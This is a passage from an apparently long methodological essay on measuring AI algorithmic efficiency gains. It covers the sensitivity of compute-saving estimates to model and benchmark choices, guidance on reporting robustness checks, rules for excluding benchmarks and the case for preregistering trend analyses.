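Scher concludes that outliers are not the main cause of the high estimate, and the table supports this. Even using the lowest slope at every threshold, the weighted average would be 22-fold a year, so no single model explains the finding that catch-up is much faster than 3-fold a year.

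The table gives much less support to any particular number. At three of the nine thresholds, removing one model raises the estimated saving to thousands-fold or millions-fold. The lines for thresholds of 35 and above cover less than eight months, so a chance difference between two models becomes an enormous yearly rate. In an extreme example from Ho and colleagues, GPT-5 matched Grok 4 about a month later with a fifth of the compute, which would amount to a 244-million-fold saving over a year.

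In the comments, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who co-wrote *A Rosetta Stone*, objected that the result came mainly from Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Both are widely thought to have used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient algorithms, and starting from an inefficient model makes later progress look rapid. Scher replied that Llama 3.1-405B mattered at only one threshold, where another model had more influence. Without Grok 3, the slope at 45 was still 3.5. Removing both models from the whole analysis lowered the weighted average from 57-fold to 44-fold and left the median at 16-fold.

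Shah then withdrew the claim and admitted not having looked at the leave-one-out results carefully enough. Shah still thought that the drop to 44 was large for two data points, that the median was preferable, and that a method with such widely varying results was unreliable. Scher agreed that the exact figure was uncertain and gave an overall estimate of 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. Both accepted that 3-fold was too low for catch-up progress. For the year to September 2026, Scher forecast a 20-fold saving at a score of 65, and Shah's forecast implied about 13-fold.

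The median can also be less stable than the weighted average. When Scher included models with less certain compute estimates, the median rose from 16-fold to 70-fold, while the weighted average hardly moved. One of the added models is Grok 4, which produces absurd slopes at high thresholds, but these slopes get almost no weight in the weighted average.

Errors in the compute figures can also distort the estimates, because the method always selects the model with the least compute. Early versions of the analysis gave savings as high as 200-fold because of a couple of outliers, including Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B and Aya Expanse 8B, whose compute estimates Scher now believes were wrong.

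### Models matter more than benchmarks

Neither analysis includes a leave-one-benchmark-out check of the saving. Ho and colleagues refitted their index on random subsets of benchmarks and found that the yearly rise in capability ranged from 0.43 to 0.64, but they did not record the compute saving. If k and the growth of compute stayed fixed, the top of that range would imply a saving 3.5 times as large as the bottom. Part of this variation would cancel in a full refit, because rescaling the index multiplies ΔC and k equally. The choice of LLaMA family alone changes the saving by a factor of five. A check that dropped only benchmarks would therefore make the 6-fold estimate seem more certain than it is, since every refit would take k from the same 12 models, all from Meta.

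Scher's check, by contrast, drops models but keeps all ten benchmarks, so it doesn't test how much the estimate depends on any one benchmark. Removing one could move models across the thresholds. A model that averages 45 across the ten and scores 90 on the removed benchmark would average 40 on the other nine. Claude 3.7 Sonnet missed the threshold of 50 by a tenth of a point, so even a small rise in its average would put it over.

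The best 2026 evidence on this contrast comes from Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*. They studied 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and excluded reasoning models. They separated the effect of compute from the effects of the developer and the release period. They estimate that the compute saving shared across developers was 7.5-fold between the first period (October 2022 to September 2023) and the last (July 2024 to March 2025), or roughly 3.5-fold a year. On MATH Level 5, the estimate for the same periods is 11-fold.

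They also fitted smaller sets of models. The same formula applied to their published coefficients gives very different savings.

| Models in the fit | Number | Saving between the two periods |
|---|---|---|
| All | 809 | 7.5-fold |
| Major developers | 122 | 2.2-fold |
| Major developers, less training compute | 61 | 1.7-fold |
| Major developers, more training compute | 61 | 51-fold |

The estimated saving changes from 7.5 to 11 with a different benchmark, but ranges from 1.7 to 51 depending on which models are included. The smaller samples are noisy, and the estimates of 1.7 and 2.2 are statistically compatible with no saving. Mertens and colleagues also reran the analysis without 16 proprietary models whose compute figures were outside estimates, and their main conclusions held. But the smallest amount of compute used to reach a score of 15% fell 50-fold among major developers and about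 8,000-fold when they included small developers.

The gap between the last two rows may also be real. If better algorithms help large training runs more than small ones, k changes and no single saving applies at every scale. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a review from February 2026, describes experiments in which switching from an older design to the transformer reduced the compute needed 6.3-fold at 10^15 FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the usual formula as misspecified because the saving varies with scale. The transformer experiments used tiny models, so applying their results to frontier training requires a very long extrapolation. Refits that assume a constant k cannot test whether k varies.

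Some estimates don't use capability indices. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* uses the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a fixed pretraining loss as fast as possible. The compute needed fell about 1.6-fold a year with the data held constant, and about 2.2-fold with a rough allowance for better data. Neither figure depends on k. The first doesn't depend on a choice of benchmarks either, but the allowance for better data in the second uses scores from a single benchmark, the common-sense test HellaSwag. Both figures cover only models about the size of GPT-2 and leave out later training stages. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a 3.2-fold yearly gain (90% interval 1.5 to 6.8), estimated from the falling price of running open-weight models at a fixed score, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware.

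The evidence for a saving of at least 2-fold to 3-fold a year is fairly good because it comes from several kinds of data. Higher figures depend much more on which models the analyst includes. The Epoch AI review's best guess is 10-fold when counting all stages of training, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, which is almost as wide as the range from the three LLaMA families.

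## How to report the checks

A published range is hard to use unless the analyst explains how they produced it. For example, Ho and colleagues report a range from random subsets of benchmarks but don't give the share of benchmarks in each subset, so readers can't tell how much uncertainty the range implies.

### Current practice and guidance

Many papers on AI evaluation report no uncertainty. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) reviewed 28 results from fairness tests of AI hiring tools, of which 21 were single numbers with no measure of variability. *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI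 development* (2025) found that 39% of 46 papers gave no such measure, and another 22% gave a plus-or-minus value without explaining what it meant.

These reviews cover scores on individual tests, so they are only indirect evidence about estimates of progress. Some studies have checked how the choice of benchmarks affects overall scores. For example, *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), which compares ten models, recomputed its overall scores after removing each benchmark in turn.

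Analysts who combine published scores are also limited by gaps in the original reports. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined about 100,000 results and found that 96.5% of model, benchmark and metric combinations lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce the score. Only one party had reported a score for 98% of model and benchmark pairs. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold in about half of cases, so the choice of source for each score can also affect a trend.

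Existing guidance covers many of the necessary details. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends printing the standard error under each score, along with the number of questions and the number of groups of related questions. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, allowing for these groups tripled the standard error. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI developers, asks for a measure of uncertainty and, for full credit, the number of runs. The NeurIPS conference checklist, reproduced in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026), asks authors which sources of variation their error bars include. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) adds the resampling unit, which readers need to interpret a bootstrap.

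Government bodies have also begun to publish guidance. In January 2026, the US standards agency NIST released a draft on benchmark evaluations. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* lists analysis and reporting as one of its three parts. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), published in July by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on the NIST draft but excludes the interpretation of results.

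NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on all similar questions. The second has a wider interval, so two models can differ clearly on the first but not on the second. The same distinction applies to a rate of progress measured on a particular set of benchmarks.

### A reporting list

Most of this guidance concerns a model's score on one benchmark. An analyst who publishes a rate of progress across many benchmarks should also do the following:

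1. State the claim with its unit, its period and the models it covers. A number of points means little without the scale, and the period can matter as much as the data.
2. Say whether the claim is about these benchmarks or about others like them. Only the wider claim needs a band for the choice of benchmarks. METR states explicitly that its intervals concern the wider claim.
3. Say what each check resamples or removes and what it holds fixed, such as the anchors, the break date or the list of frontier models. Uncertainty about anything fixed is missing from the band.
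4. Give the number of benchmarks, models, frontier models and draws, and the share of benchmarks in each random subset. Without that share, readers can't convert the spread into a standard error.
5. Name the most influential benchmark and give the slope without it. Readers who distrust that benchmark can then use the second figure.
6. Give separate bands for benchmarks and for models. Together they show which new data would help most.
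7. Count the refits that failed, and explain why they failed and how the band treats them. Failures are rarely random, because they tend to occur when a draw loses the benchmarks that link old and new models.
8. Publish the code and the exact table of scores, with the source of each score. Indices change as new results arrive. Epoch AI's published scores make it possible to check how much its earlier trend depends on GPT-4.

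### A sample table and two summaries

Most of this fits in a short table. All the numbers here are invented, and every slope uses the same unit as the full fit.

| Item | Invented result |
|---|---|
| Claim | Trend slope of frontier models, January 2024 to June 2026 |
| Data | 32 benchmarks and 140 models, 15 of them frontier models |
| Slope with all data | 12.0 points a year |
| 95% band from resampling benchmarks | 8.9 to 15.1 |
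| 95% band from resampling models | 10.0 to 14.0 |
| 95% band from resampling both | 8.4 to 15.6 |
| Slopes after removing one benchmark | 11.0 to 12.5 |
| Most influential benchmark | K, a mathematics test (slope without it: 11.0) |
| Slope without all five mathematics tests | 9.4 |
| Slopes after removing five random benchmarks | 10.7 to 13.3 in 95% of 500 draws |
| Draws for each bootstrap | 2,000 |
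| Failed refits when resampling benchmarks | 41, all because no benchmark linked the oldest and newest models |
| Fixed in every refit | Start and end dates, coverage rule, shape of the score curve |

An example of an overstated summary is "AI capabilities are improving by 12 points a year, and this result is robust, since removing any single benchmark changes it by less than 10%."

An accurate summary would be "From January 2024 to June 2026, frontier models gained about 12 points a year on this index. Similar benchmarks and models would probably have given a rate between 8 and 16. Without the mathematics tests, the rate is about 9."

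The first version gives both numbers correctly, but it applies a result about one index and one period to AI capabilities in general. It also presents a small leave-one-out change as proof of robustness, although removing one benchmark out of 32 will usually change little. The second version uses the widest band and mentions the mathematics tests because removing them lowers the slope more than removing five random benchmarks normally does.

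Although only 41 of the 2,000 refits failed, they could affect the lower end of the 95% band, which is roughly the 50th lowest slope. If all the failed draws would have given very low slopes, the true 50th lowest would be the ninth lowest of the successful ones, and the band would start at about 7.9 instead of 8.9. With 50 or more failures, the successful draws would no longer be enough to put a lower limit on the band. An analyst with that many should fix the cause, for instance by using random weights that keep every benchmark in the fit.

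### Wording a fragile result

When a result keeps its direction across the checks but changes in size, the summary should state the direction first and then the range, without a precise central figure. For the 2024 speed-up, an accurate sentence would be: "The later rate was faster in every refit, but the estimated ratio ranged from 1.3 to 3.0, depending mainly on how we treated GPT-4." Epoch AI used similar wording in April 2026, reporting strong evidence of a speed-up but adding that "we cannot pin down a precise growth rate".

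"The sign never changed" is weak evidence if it refers only to leave-one-out refits. With 32 benchmarks, removing one typically moves an estimate by less than a fifth of its standard error. An estimate one standard error above zero would therefore normally stay positive in all 32 refits, even though its 95% interval would include zero. The analyst should also report how often the sign changed across bootstrap resamples.

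When a result depends on one benchmark, the summary should give the estimates with and without it together. For the earlier six-benchmark example, the summary could read, "The average slope is 0.70 with benchmark F and 0.52 without it." It would be true but misleading to write that the result holds when any one of the other five benchmarks is removed. The dependence alone doesn't show that F is faulty. F may measure a kind of work on which progress really is faster, or, in a stitched index, it may be the main link between older and newer models. The analyst should say which explanation seems more likely and why.

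Some benchmark always has the largest effect, so the analyst should also consider how large that effect would be by chance. In the invented table, the largest of 32 changes would typically be about 0.65 points if no benchmark were unusual. Removing K lowers the slope by 1.0 point, somewhat more than that.

Comparing two intervals by eye is a poor way to judge such a change, because both estimates use mostly the same data. Miller recommends analysing differences directly when two models answer the same questions, and the same reasoning applies to two versions of a trend. In *The Price of Intelligence*, for example, an index of AI prices, adjusted for capability, falls by 0.75 log points a year with all ten anchor benchmarks (95% interval 0.43 to 1.07) and by 0.35 without six of them (0.00 to 0.71). The two intervals overlap, but the interval for the difference runs from 0.23 to 0.59, so the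 variation from resampling prices can't explain the change on its own. These intervals leave out uncertainty in the capability scores.

### When to exclude a benchmark for good

Excluding a benchmark permanently, rather than for one refit, changes the main estimate, so the exclusion needs a reason that doesn't depend on that estimate.

Errors are the clearest reason to correct or remove a benchmark. If its answer key contains wrong answers or its scoring program rejects correct solutions, its scores don't measure what they should. Correcting the errors is better than deleting the benchmark, because deletion may also remove links between models. The analyst should look equally hard for errors in every benchmark. If only benchmarks with surprising slopes are checked, the corrections will mostly remove surprising slopes, even if the other benchmarks contain just as many errors.

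Training-data contamination can also justify exclusion, but it is harder to establish. The best evidence comes from outside the trend. Bean and colleagues cite GSM8K, where models scored much lower on a new set of similar questions. They recommend that benchmark makers keep some questions private so that others can repeat this comparison.

*The Price of Intelligence* had to rely on a weaker test. It checked whether models with the same estimated capability but different release years scored differently on a benchmark, and flagged six of the nine anchors it could test. Contamination would produce this pattern, but so would faster progress on the skills a benchmark measures. Such a test tends to flag benchmarks with unusually steep trends, and might well flag F in the six-benchmark example. Removing these benchmarks lowers the estimated rate of progress whether or not they are contaminated.

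The paper acknowledges that its list of excluded benchmarks comes from its own audit, so the change in the result when they are removed can't confirm that the audit flagged the right ones. It therefore reports the yearly fall in log price with and without the flagged benchmarks, using three ways of handling errors in the capability scores.

| Treatment of errors in capability | All ten anchors | Without the flagged six |
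|---|---|---|
| Chosen in advance | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Regression calibration | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| No correction | 0.89 | 0.38 |

Under the treatment chosen in advance, the difference of 0.17 has an interval from −0.32 to 0.67, so the exclusion may have had no effect. An author who published only the bottom row could have presented the effect as large and well established.

A good exclusion rule is one that someone else could apply without seeing any slopes. *The Price of Intelligence* used such a rule to choose its ten anchors. Each needed at least ten scores for models from before July 2024, at least ten for later models, and enough spread among the later scores to tell those models apart. Ho and colleagues also followed such a rule when they separated the benchmarks that developers report from the others. Deleting a benchmark because its slope is far from the others is selection after seeing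 the result, even if the analyst later finds a plausible reason. Analysts can test a decision by asking whether they would have made it if the benchmark had moved the slope the other way.

If the evidence is doubtful, a paper should keep the benchmark in its main estimate and also report the slope without it, much as METR did with its public tasks.

### Fixing the checks in advance

An analyst who can drop any one of 32 benchmarks, choose among three break dates and select frontier models in four ways could compute 384 versions of one slope ratio. Each choice might be defensible, but reporting only the favourable versions would hide how much the result varies.

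Even with only six benchmarks, an analyst can remove two in 15 ways, and the average slope of the remaining four ranges from 0.50 to 0.83. The analyst could report either extreme as a "robustness check with two benchmarks removed", depending on whether they wanted to show slow or fast progress. Publishing all 15 results prevents this. When there are too many results to list, a chart of the whole distribution also works.

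AI systems make this problem worse because they can produce many analyses with little effort. *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) warns that researchers could use AI to generate many outcomes and choose the ones they want. A multiverse analysis, which runs every reasonable combination of choices, only partly solves this. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) points out that someone still has to decide which combinations are reasonable, and can do so selectively.

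The usual protection is preregistration, in which researchers publish their plan before they run the analysis. *Reproducibility* (2025) notes that AI research venues don't require it. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues that preregistration is more necessary, rather than pointless, when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, because nothing else discourages researchers from trying version after version. The same reasoning applies to leave-one-out refits that take a few seconds each. According to the paper, a plan can specify intervals and robustness checks as well as hypothesis tests.

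For a trend, the plan should specify the period, the coverage and exclusion rules, the definition of the frontier, the groups of benchmarks to remove and the main measure. It should also define a fragile result, for example as a slope that changes by more than a quarter when one benchmark is removed. Zhu set a threshold of 15 percentage points in advance for one hypothesis, found a drop of 14.9 points and reported the hypothesis as not met.

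Preregistration gives less protection here than in a new experiment, because most benchmark scores are already public. When choosing which groups to remove, an analyst may already know that mathematics scores rose quickly. A stronger test is to publish the plan and code now and apply them unchanged to models that come out later.

A plan can also turn out to be wrong. *The Price of Intelligence* took its August 2026 prices from live web pages and all earlier prices from archived ones. Its rule, set before the author looked at the August figures, would have included that month. But the index fell sharply in August even though the median price of models listed in both July and August didn't change, so the fall reflected the change of source. The author ended the main analysis in July, disclosed that this decision was made after seeing the data, and reported the yearly fall both without August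 (0.51 log points) and with it (0.73).
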